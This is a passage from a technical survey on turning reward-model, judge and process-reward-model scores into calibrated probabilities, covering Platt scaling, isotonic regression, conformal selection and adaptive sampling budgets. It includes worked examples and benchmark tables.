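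| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which writes a critique and then a score | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 used as a judge | 67.1 | 57.6 |
| Ordinal model (32B) with quality labels | 64.6 | 67.3 |

The benchmarks contain different questions, so the two scores in each row are not directly comparable, but the order of the models is informative. GPT-4o scored 2.5 points higher than the ordinal model on preference but almost ten points lower on correctness. A developer choosing between them by agreement with people would have picked the one that was worse at finding correct answers. The scalar model had the highest preference score of the listed models and came close to the highest on correctness, so a model that learns from comparisons can still provide a useful signal about correctness. How useful that signal is also depends on the subject. The ordinal model scored 77% on competition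 mathematics but only 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

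## Turning a reward score into a probability

A developer can estimate the probability that an answer with a reward score of 3 is correct by checking how often answers with scores near 3 are correct. This requires a set of answers whose correctness is known. The method works for a scalar reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary, and for a verifier or judge whose scores are too high or too low.

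### Fitting a curve to labelled answers

The developer first collects answers from the policy that will be deployed, using the kind of questions users will ask, and marks each answer right or wrong. The developer then splits the data into a fitting set and a test set, keeping all answers to the same question together so that the test uses new questions. Next, the developer uses the fitting set to fit a curve that maps reward scores to the share of answers that are correct, freezes the curve, and measures its Brier score and calibration error on the test set.

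If labels are scarce, the developer can use cross-fitting, as in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026). This method divides the answers into ten parts, fits the curve on nine, applies it to the tenth and repeats this for each part, so every answer gets a probability from a curve fitted without it.

Platt scaling, a method from 1999, uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

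$$p=\sigma(a\cdot s+b)$$

Suppose the fit gives $a=0.8$ and $b=-1.5$. A score of 3 then becomes $\sigma(0.9)=0.71$, whereas the raw sigmoid, $\sigma(3)$, would give 0.95. The probability is one half at a score of 1.875, and $a$ determines how steeply it rises with the score. Sign conventions vary, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) writes the curve as $1/(1+e^{As+B})$, where $A$ is negative if higher scores go with better answers.

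The fit minimises the same logarithmic loss used to train a verifier, but it adjusts only two numbers. At the minimum, the average probability over the answers used for the fit equals the share of them that are correct, because otherwise changing $b$ would lower the loss.

If the score is already between 0 and 1, the developer can fit the curve to its log-odds:

$$p=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{s}{1-s}+b\right)$$

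A score that is already calibrated then passes through unchanged, with $a=1$ and $b=0$. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports very different values for Laya, a model that chooses among listed options. On questions with eleven or more options, the fit gave $a=0.25$ and $b=-0.45$, which lowers the median confidence from 0.999 to 0.78.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs, called logits, by a number $T$ before they become probabilities. *Know What You Don't Know* gives the version for a reward model with one logit for "good" and one for "bad", which simplifies to

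$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{bad}}}{T}\right)$$

Temperature scaling with $T=2$ turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.81. It is Platt scaling with $a=1/T$ and $b=0$, so a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for every $T$, even if only 30% of the answers given that probability are correct. It is also a poor fit for scalar reward models, which need $b$ to set the zero point.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of an answer being right never falls as its score rises. It sorts the labelled answers by score, gives each a value of 1 if right or 0 if wrong, and averages neighbouring values wherever a higher score has a lower value. Suppose six answers, from lowest to highest score, have the values 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second value is higher than the third, so the method averages them to 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth value, so the method averages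 all three to 1/3. The estimated probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

The steps can fit shapes that a single sigmoid can't, but in this example the two highest scores get a probability of 1 based on only two answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* therefore recommends more validation data for isotonic regression than for Platt scaling. With enough data, the choice often matters little. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) applied both methods to P(True) from Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics questions. Both reduced the ECE by 39% to 83%, and neither was better in every case.

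### Why the ranking stays the same

A strictly increasing calibration curve keeps scores in the same order, so best-of-N sampling picks the same answer and AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates how well reward models select responses across many prompts, checks that applying one increasing transformation to all scores leaves the selected set unchanged. If a reward model gives wrong answers high scores, calibration lowers the probability for every answer with such a score, including the correct ones.

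The fit can improve the ranking only if it uses information besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds the length of the response, because judges often favour long responses regardless of quality, and reports that this improves the ranking. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) adds each answer's rank among the candidates for the same question and how far its score is from their average.

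### The same score on different prompts

A further problem is that a score can mean different things for different prompts. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, describe this with a separate function for each prompt $x$, the chance that an answer with score $r$ is correct:

$$h_x(r)=P(V=1\mid R=r)$$

Here $R$ is the reward score of an answer to that prompt, and $V$ is 1 if the answer passes a final check, such as a set of hidden program tests. A curve fitted to all prompts together estimates the average of these functions,

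$$p(r)=\sum_x w_x(r)\,h_x(r)$$

where $w_x(r)$ is the share of answers with score $r$ that belong to prompt $x$.

Suppose answers with a score of 2 are correct 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one. If both prompts are equally common at that score, the fitted probability is 0.5. This is perfectly calibrated over the two prompts together but is off by 0.4 on each. Its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a method that gives 0.9 on the easy prompt and 0.1 on the hard one. No choice of $a$ and $b$ can give the two prompts different probabilities, because the formula uses only the score, which is 2 for both.

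The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If the easy prompt becomes three times as common as the hard one, 70% of answers with a score of 2 are correct, but the frozen curve still gives 0.5. Dughmi and colleagues warn that a single calibration rule may not transfer when the mix of prompts changes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* suggests using separate calibration data for different kinds of prompts, such as coding and creative writing. This helps with differences between kinds of prompts but not within them, and each kind needs its own labels.

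The offset between prompts cancels when a developer compares two responses to the same prompt. *WildReward* (2026) fits Platt scaling to the gap between the two scores on half of a benchmark and tests it on the other half. The result estimates how likely the reward model is to have picked the better response, but both responses could still be wrong.

### When answers can be checked at a cost

If a reliable check exists but takes many more resources than scoring, a system can use reward scores without turning them into probabilities. Dughmi and colleagues study a system that generates candidate answers, scores them and verifies some of them until one passes. Generating and scoring an answer costs $c_{\text{rew}}$, and verifying it costs $c_{\text{ver}}$.

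If $h_x$ were known, the cheapest policy would verify an answer whenever its chance of being correct exceeded a threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$c_{\text{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{h_x(R)-\tau,\,0\}\bigr]=\tau\,c_{\text{rew}}$$

Suppose generating an answer costs 1, verifying it costs 10, and half of the answers to a prompt have a 60% chance of being correct while the other half have a 10% chance. The equation becomes $5(0.6-\tau)=\tau$, so $\tau=0.5$, and the policy verifies only the better half. On a harder prompt where the chances are 6% and 1%, the threshold is 0.05, so an answer with a 6% chance is worth verifying because generating another is unlikely to produce a better one. The expected cost is $c_{\text{ver}}/\tau$, which is 20 for the first prompt and 200 for the second.

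In practice $h_x$ is unknown, so the ADAP algorithm uses only the order of the scores. It works in rounds with growing budgets, each time generating more answers, ranking all the unverified ones by score and verifying the top few. If answers with higher scores are never less likely to be correct than other answers to the same prompt, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the ideal policy.

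In tests with the costs above, ADAP did much better than that bound. It used 1,819 units per problem on mathematics and 748 on programming, compared with 602 and 180 for the smallest sufficient budget chosen in hindsight. The tests included only problems for which at least one of 512 sampled answers was correct. ADAP found a correct answer every time, while a fixed budget that used the same number of units on average succeeded in 74% of trials on mathematics and 88% on programming.

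The reward models ranked answers much better on programming than on mathematics. For each problem, the researchers calculated how often a correct answer outscored an incorrect one. The average was 0.865 across 83 programming problems but only 0.597 across 27 competition mathematics problems. On about 30% of the mathematics problems, the reward model did no better than chance. Sampling noise may explain part of this. But on such problems, a curve fitted across all prompts to map higher scores to higher probabilities can give wrong answers higher probabilities than correct ones.

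### A reward model, a judge and a decision model compared

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the most direct test of calibrated reward scores, comparing three models with the same number of labels for each. They work for FuturixAI, which built one of the models.

The scalar reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which has eight billion parameters and was trained on 26 million preference pairs. The second model was a general judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which answered a question about the response by choosing a lettered option. Its score was the probability of the letter for "correct". The paper calls this a softmax judge, after the function that produces token probabilities. FuturixAI's decision model used the same Qwen model with an added output layer, which the company had trained to return probabilities for a list of options. The researchers ran both Qwen-based models with the options in forward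 and reversed order, then averaged the results to reduce any preference for an option's position.

The first benchmark, PPE, had 5,120 answers by other language models to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, science, instruction following and programming. The tested models judged each answer as correct or incorrect. In JudgeBench (620 items), RM-Bench (3,981) and RewardBench 2 (1,723), they picked the best of several responses. The researchers split each benchmark in half by question, fitted the calibration on labels from one half, tested it on the other and repeated this 20 times.

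Without calibration, the scalar model's scores were poor probability estimates. Passing them through a sigmoid gave 0.90 where only 47% of the PPE answers were correct, and the ECE was 0.455. Calibrating on a hundred labels reduced the ECE to 0.073, close to the softmax judge's 0.059 and the decision model's 0.058. The decision model still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.809 on PPE, compared with 0.709 for the softmax judge and 0.708 for the scalar model.

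With 100 labels for each model, the Brier scores were as follows (lower is better):

| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Softmax judge | Decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.184 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.297 |
| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.214 |

Numbers in different rows aren't comparable because the tasks differ. On PPE, always guessing the base rate of 0.47 would give a Brier score of about 0.249, so the calibrated scalar model was only slightly better than a constant guess. More labels hardly helped. Even with 1,600 labels, neither the scalar model nor the softmax judge matched the uncalibrated decision model.

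The scalar model clearly beat the decision model on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, in all 20 splits. These benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, as the scalar model's training data does, so offsets between prompts cancel. The difference between preference and correctness probably matters too, because the scalar model lost in 19 of 20 splits on JudgeBench, which also compares responses to the same prompt but where the task is to pick the correct one. The scalar model ranked answers better than the decision model on two of PPE's five subjects, programming and GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

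To test whether the extra output layer explained the decision model's lead, the researchers trained new output layers on the internal activations of both Qwen-based models, using 1,600 PPE labels for each. The ordinary Qwen model reached a Brier score of 0.198 and the decision model 0.177, so FuturixAI's training had improved the internal representations as well as the output layer.

### New subjects

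Agnihotri and Kapoor also fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 mathematics answers and applied the same two numbers to the other subjects. For the decision model the fit gave $a=1.04$ and $b=-0.56$, so it mostly lowered the probabilities. A raw score of 0.5 became 0.36. The table shows the ECE before and after the fit:

| Subject | Share correct | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for fitting) | 36% | 0.084 → 0.048 | 0.133 → 0.062 |
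| General knowledge | 48% | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Instruction following | 50% | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 39% | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming | 60% | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The fit improved the decision model's calibration on all four new subjects and worsened the softmax judge's. The decision model was still overconfident about programming. When its raw score for a program was above 0.9, the program was correct only 74% of the time, compared with 94% for general-knowledge answers. The researchers suggest that a model that reads code without running it will miss errors that only hidden tests reveal. Refitting on 100 programming answers made the probabilities more conservative and reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, but it couldn't identify which high-scoring programs were wrong.

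### A policy that changes during training

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a calibration curve can stop working as training improves the policy, because the distribution of reward scores shifts. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The policy generated eight answers per problem, and training made those with above-average reward more likely. The rewards were probabilities from the decision model or the softmax judge. The researchers had fitted both calibrations on 1,024 answers from four other models and kept them fixed during training. The figure of about a hundred labels in the paper's summary refers to the earlier comparison.

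Over 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the decision model had an ECE of 0.074 and the softmax judge 0.141. The decision model's average probability stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers, and the gap showed no sign of growing. This underestimation is consistent with a change in base rate. Only 36% of the calibration answers were correct, whereas Qwen3-1.7B solved 72% of the problems in MATH500, a held-out test set, even before training.

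Training with the decision model raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards gave 72.8% and the softmax judge 75.5%. The difference between the decision model and the softmax judge was within the evaluation noise, so halving the calibration error did not demonstrably produce a better policy. This is partly because the training method uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same problem, so adding 0.1 to every reward would not have changed the updates.

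Calibration failed when the researchers trained only on 1,758 hard problems, which the original policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. The decision model's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. The researchers propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tested this. Accuracy after training was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% after training with the answer key, but the difference was not statistically significant.

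Each result comes from a single training run with one small policy and one subject. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, so it may have done well partly because it knew much more mathematics. No run took its reward from a scalar reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable a calibrated Skywork score would be during training.

### Conformal Alignment

An operator may care less about the probability that each answer is correct than about how many of the released answers are wrong. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* describes a simple way to set a threshold for this. The method uses nine tenths of the labelled data to find the lowest score at which the accepted answers reach the target accuracy, then tests that threshold on the remaining tenth. This gives a fair estimate of performance but does not guarantee it.

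Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, present a method with a guarantee. It begins with answers that have been labelled good or bad. The developer uses some of them to train a model that scores how likely an answer is to be good and sets the rest aside as a calibration set of $n$ answers. Each new answer then gets a p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{bad calibration answers scoring at least as high}\}}{n+1}$$

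Suppose the calibration set has 99 answers, and 4 bad ones score at least as high as the new answer. The p-value is $(1+4)/(99+1)=5/100$. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to be any of the 100. To be bad and have a p-value of 0.05 or less, it must be one of the five highest-scoring bad answers, and the chance of that is at most 5 in 100.

The p-value is not the chance that this particular answer is bad. If the calibration set contained only four bad answers, no new answer could have a p-value above 0.05, even one with the lowest score.

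The last step decides which answers to release from a batch of $m$. The operator chooses a maximum error rate $\alpha$, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{\alpha k}{m}$$

The system releases the answers with the $k$ lowest p-values. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method. With $\alpha=0.1$ and five new answers, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, the third is the last one within its limit, so the system releases three answers. If they are 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, it releases none. Whether the system releases an answer with a p-value of 0.05 therefore depends on the other p-values in the batch.

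The guarantee is that the average share of bad answers among those released, known as the false discovery rate, is at most $\alpha$. The average is over repeated draws of calibration data and new answers, so a single batch can be worse. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each topic separately, so a system could keep the share of bad answers within 10% overall while having a much higher share on medical questions.

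Since the p-value depends only on the order of the scores, an unbounded reward score would work without Platt scaling. If the scores rank answers poorly, the guarantee still holds, but the system releases fewer good answers. Small calibration sets have a similar effect. With 99 calibration answers, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. For a batch of 500 and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit $\alpha k/m$ only reaches 0.01 at $k=100$, so the system releases either at least 100 answers or none.

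Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, scoring answers with a regression on several confidence signals. The actual error rate stayed within the target. For comparison, they released answers whenever P(True) was at least $1-\alpha$, and the error rate exceeded the target because the models were overconfident. At a target of 5%, the method released about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. A few hundred labelled answers were usually enough.

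The guarantee is only as meaningful as the labels that mark outputs as good. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as good if it shared enough words with a reference answer. In a second test, on chest X-ray reports, a generated report counted as good if it matched a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 labels assigned by an automatic program. Neither test used human judgements of the generated text.

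### Conformal abstention

An operator may instead want to fix how many questions the system answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, set a threshold on an uncertainty score so that the system answers at least a chosen share of new questions, $1-\alpha$, on average. They then estimate a lower bound on the accuracy of those answers:

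$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{answered})\ge\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+1/(n+1)}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers among $n$ calibration answers, and $1-\beta$ is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that pass the threshold. Suppose 600 of 1,000 calibration answers are correct, the system answers half of the questions, and $1-\beta$ is 0.75. The lower bound on accuracy is then about 90%, compared with 60% accuracy when the system answers every question.

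The derivation treats $c/n$ as the exact chance that a new answer is correct, but it is only an estimate. With 1,000 answers and 60% accuracy, the estimate's standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the bound is only approximate. For a stricter guarantee, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points to COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a limit with high probability.

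Xu and colleagues tested their method on six datasets with models of three to eight billion parameters. The average accuracy of the released answers was 75.0% with their own uncertainty score, which a classifier calculates from the model's internal activations. With Gemma-3-4B, this score had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.50 to 0.70 for P(True), but unlike P(True), the classifier learned from labelled examples.

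### When new answers differ from the calibration data

Conformal Alignment and conformal abstention both require exchangeable data, which means that shuffling the calibration answers and the new ones together would not change their joint probability. This holds if both sets are random samples of the same policy's answers to the same stream of questions. It fails if the developer updates the policy or if users start asking harder questions. In the hard-problem experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, for instance, 83% of the answers were wrong, compared with 64% in the calibration data. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) extends this approach to answers that arrive one at a time, and *Multivariate Conformal Selection* (2025) extends it to several quality criteria at once.

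Easier questions can raise the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, even when the error rate among released answers stays the same. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example in which each question has a known chance $z$ of a correct answer and the system answers when $z$ is at least 0.8. If $z$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the system answers 20% of questions and gets a tenth of those wrong, so 2% of all questions receive a wrong answer. If $z$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the system answers 40% of questions and still gets a tenth of those wrong, so the share doubles to 4%.

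## Scoring reasoning before it is finished

The methods in the last section calibrate the score of a finished answer. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after each step, while the policy is still working on the problem. An operator can use these scores to abandon a failing attempt, hand the problem to a stronger model, or decide how many attempts to make. These decisions require an estimate of how likely the policy is to succeed, not just a ranking.

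Developers usually insert a marker after every step and read the PRM's output there. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", calculated the same way as a judge's score.

### How developers label the steps

People can mark each reasoning step by hand. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, tested PRMs on VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions to problems with images. Annotators had marked 26,950 steps in these solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, over nine per solution on average.

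A cheaper way to label a prefix (the question and the steps so far) is to complete it repeatedly. The label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, so 12 successes in 16 attempts give 0.75. Developers then train the PRM with the same logarithmic loss as a verifier, but use this share as the label instead of 0 or 1.

The two kinds of label can disagree. Suppose the third step of a solution contains the slip "7 × 8 = 54". An annotator marks the step incorrect, but if the model recovers from the slip in 5 of 16 completions, the completion label is 0.31. A correct step can also get a low completion label if it leads into a calculation that the model rarely finishes.

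Completion labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, a label from eight completions has a standard error of 0.18. If it is 0.05, all eight completions fail about two-thirds of the time, giving a label of 0.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park et al.) used both kinds of PRM. Its main one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on labels that several labelling methods agreed on. Another, Math-Shepherd, was trained on labels derived from completions alone, which made it less precise at locating errors.

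### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N sampling needs one number per solution, so a developer has to pool the step scores. Take a solution whose four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85:

| Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.29 |
| Last step | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.78 |

The right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. If each score is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying would count the same uncertainty several times. For example, if a policy's chance of success stayed at 0.7 over three steps, multiplying would give 0.34 instead of 0.7.

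Taking the minimum step score means rating a solution by its weakest step. This suits labels for step correctness, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. With scores for eventual success, a low score followed by a high one may only mean that the policy recovered from a bad start. Qiao and colleagues use the average, which can hide a single mistake. For example, a solution with nine steps scored 1 and one scored 0 averages 0.9. An averaged score may still rank solutions well, but an operator who wants a probability would have to calibrate it separately.

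### Success depends on the model that continues

For a finished answer, correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. For a prefix, the chance of success depends on which model writes the rest. Park and colleagues therefore define the target for a particular policy $\pi$, a question $q$ and the steps $x_{1:t}$ written so far:

$$p^{\pi}=P(\pi\text{ reaches a correct answer}\mid q,\,x_{1:t})$$

Suppose a strong model completed the training prefixes, and it succeeds from a certain point 80% of the time. The PRM gives that point 0.85. If a small model has to continue and succeeds only 30% of the time, the score is 0.55 too high. Qiao and colleagues split this error into two parts, where $\pi_1$ is the model that produced the labels and $\pi_2$ the model in use:

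$$r-p^{\pi_2}=\bigl(r-p^{\pi_1}\bigr)+\bigl(p^{\pi_1}-p^{\pi_2}\bigr)$$

In the example, the parts are 0.05 and 0.50. More training data from the strong model could remove the 0.05 but would not change the 0.50.

They looked for both parts in a PRM for problems with images. On held-out problems of a familiar kind, with labels from the original models, its errors centred on zero. Its errors were much larger on geometry problems that they had excluded from training. When they measured success with completions from a small two-billion-parameter model, the PRM's scores were too high even on familiar problems. The overestimate was larger on MathVision, a harder set, but those problems were also new to the PRM, so the weaker model accounts for only part of it.

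### Predicting quantiles of the success rate

Park and colleagues calibrated PRMs separately for six open models with one to eight billion parameters. They drew 500 problems at random from the MATH training set. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, then eight completions from every prefix of every solution. For solutions of 20 steps, that comes to 640,000 completions per model.

A PRM trained on success rates tends to predict their average over prefixes that look alike. Many of those prefixes have a lower chance than the average, and a system that plans from the average will make too few attempts on them. The researchers therefore gave the PRM three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. All three started at the PRM's original score, and training adjusted them together with a small set of added weights inside the network. For a quantile level $\beta$, a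 prediction $r$ and a measured success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$L_\beta=\beta\max(0,\tilde p-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,r-\tilde p)$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a prediction that is 0.2 too high adds 0.18 to the loss, while one that is 0.2 too low adds 0.02. Per unit of increase, raising $r$ slightly increases the loss by $1-\beta$ for each success rate below it and reduces the loss by $\beta$ for each one above it. These effects balance when a share $\beta$ of the success rates lies below $r$, which makes $r$ the $\beta$-quantile. This wouldn't work for finished answers, whose labels are 0 or 1, because every quantile would also be 0 or 1.

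The tests used 500 problems like those in the calibration data (MATH500) and 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table shows ECE for three of the six models, with the median as the calibrated prediction. R1-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

| Model | Test | Solved in one attempt | ECE before | ECE after |
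|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH500 | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AIME | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

ECE fell for all six models on both tests. Nearly all of the original error came from scores that were too high. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates accounted for 0.402 of the 0.414 mean squared error.

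The ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B is weak evidence that the PRM is well calibrated, because the model almost never solves an AIME problem and a PRM that always output 0 would do about as well. For R1-Qwen-7B, always outputting 0 would give an ECE of roughly 0.14, so 0.069 is a real improvement.

A second metric in the paper gives every bin the same weight, however few prefixes it contains. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, ECE fell from 0.284 to 0.078, but the equal-weight error fell only from 0.458 to 0.399. Most prefixes now had low, roughly accurate scores, but the few high scores still tended to be far too high. An operator who continues only promising attempts would rely on the high scores.

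The researchers also fitted three simpler corrections to the same data: temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. These helped with weak models such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were too high nearly everywhere. On AIME they typically failed, and the quantile method had lower error. The fine-tuned PRM can take account of the question and how far the solution has progressed, which a single correction curve cannot do.

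### How many attempts to make

With a calibrated estimate, an operator can work out how many attempts a question needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. For at least one success with probability $C$, the operator needs

$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. At $C=0.99$ a question with $p=0.5$ needs 7 attempts and one with $p=0.1$ needs 44. If the true chance is 0.5 but the PRM gives 0.9, the formula orders only 2 attempts, and the chance that at least one is correct is 75% instead of 99%.

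Park and colleagues call this instance-adaptive scaling. They set $C$ to 0.99, capped the number of attempts at 64 and used the 10% quantile as a cautious value of $p$. The calibrated PRM decided how many answers to generate, and the original PRM picked the best of them. On MATH500 the accuracy was as follows, with the share of the 64-attempt budget in brackets:

| Model | One attempt | 64 attempts | Adaptive, raw scores | Adaptive, calibrated scores |
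|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (2%) | 46.2% (64%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (2%) | 83.7% (23%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (2%) | 85.7% (31%) |

With raw scores, the system made 1.04 attempts per question on average, so it did no better than a single attempt. At $C=0.99$, the formula gives one attempt only if $p$ is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have given nearly every question such a score before the model wrote any steps. The number of attempts was also the same for all six models, because the PRM's only input at that point is the question, which is the same for every model.

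The calibrated system kept most of the gain from 64 attempts while using less compute, and it made about four times as many attempts on the hardest MATH500 problems as on the easiest. These figures don't isolate the benefit of adapting the number of attempts to each question, because for Qwen-2.5-7B, making 15 attempts at every question would use as much compute as the adaptive system and might come close to the same accuracy.

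The paper also proves a lower bound of $C(1-\tilde\beta)$ on the chance of success, where $\tilde\beta$ is at least as large as the chosen quantile level. If the 10% quantile held exactly, the bound would be 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. The proof assumes that there is no cap on attempts, that new questions resemble the calibration questions and that the PRM always picks a correct answer when one exists. The last assumption is far from true for some PRMs. When ReasonEval-7B picked from 64 answers by Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0%, compared with 79.9% for a single attempt. With more attempts, there are more wrong answers that such a PRM may overrate, and calibrating the number of attempts doesn't improve its choices.

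Raw scores are sometimes useful. Math-Shepherd's were less extreme and led to about five attempts per MATH500 question. For Qwen-2.5-7B, using these raw scores gave 84.4% accuracy with 8.5% of the budget, while using calibrated scores gave 83.5% with 10.5%.

The AIME results are too noisy to settle much. R1-Qwen-7B scored 26.7% with 64 attempts but 18.0% with the calibrated budget, which was 96% as large. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 11.7% to 18.9% with 91% of the budget. These small reductions in budget can't explain such large changes in score. The test has only 60 problems, and the fixed-budget scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, as a single run would give, while the adaptive scores are averages over 100 trials.

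The formula also allocates the most attempts to questions the model can't answer, because any estimate below about 7% triggers all 64. Llama-3.2-1B used all 64 attempts on AIME and solved 1.7% of the problems. The researchers point out that a system could instead answer "I don't know" or pass such questions to a stronger model.

### Adjusting the budget during a solution

In beam search, a system extends several partial solutions by one step, scores the results and keeps only the best. Park and colleagues started from a version that keeps eight partial solutions and tries eight continuations of each. If the weakest partial solution has an estimated 10% chance of success, the formula gives 44 continuations in total, so six for each partial solution are enough. Another version fixes the number of continuations and varies how many partial solutions it keeps.

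For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, ordinary beam search reached 86.8%. Varying the continuations gave 85.6% with 58% of that budget, and varying the survivors gave 85.4% with 53%. For R1-Qwen-7B, both versions beat ordinary beam search with little more than a third of its budget. To save time, the researchers applied beam search only at every fifth step and ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

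### Optimal transport

The quantile method requires a developer to choose the quantile levels before training, and because its loss treats each level separately, the predicted 90% quantile can come out below the 80% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. For numbers on a line, the most efficient way is to keep them in order, so that the lowest value goes to the lowest target and the median to the median.

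Their method learns such a map from raw PRM scores to measured success rates. The map depends on the PRM's internal activations $h$ for the prefix, so different prefixes get different corrections. A neural network computes a function $g(x,h)$ that is convex in $x$, and the map is its slope:

$$T(x,h)=\frac{\partial g(x,h)}{\partial x}$$

The slope of a convex function never falls, so a higher quantile can't be lower than a lower one. The developer can also ask for any quantile after training.

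Ma and colleagues use the whole distribution to set the number of attempts. They take $M$ evenly spaced quantiles $\hat p^{(1)},\dots,\hat p^{(M)}$ and find the smallest $N$ for which

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl[1-\bigl(1-\hat p^{(m)}\bigr)^N\Bigr]\ge C$$

Suppose the PRM's output doesn't distinguish between an easy question, with $p=0.9$, and a hard one, with $p=0.1$, and both are equally likely. The average is 0.5, so at $C=0.99$ the earlier formula gives 7 attempts. The new rule gives 38, because almost all of the risk comes from the hard case.

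They trained on the same 500 MATH problems and compared the method with their own version of quantile regression, which uses 11 levels and a single added layer. With the Qwen PRM, optimal transport reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH problems and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for quantile regression. The MATH figures include problems from the training data, so AIME is the fairer test. For two of the six models, the ECE on AIME was:

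| PRM | Model | Raw | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Math-Shepherd | R1-Qwen-7B | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

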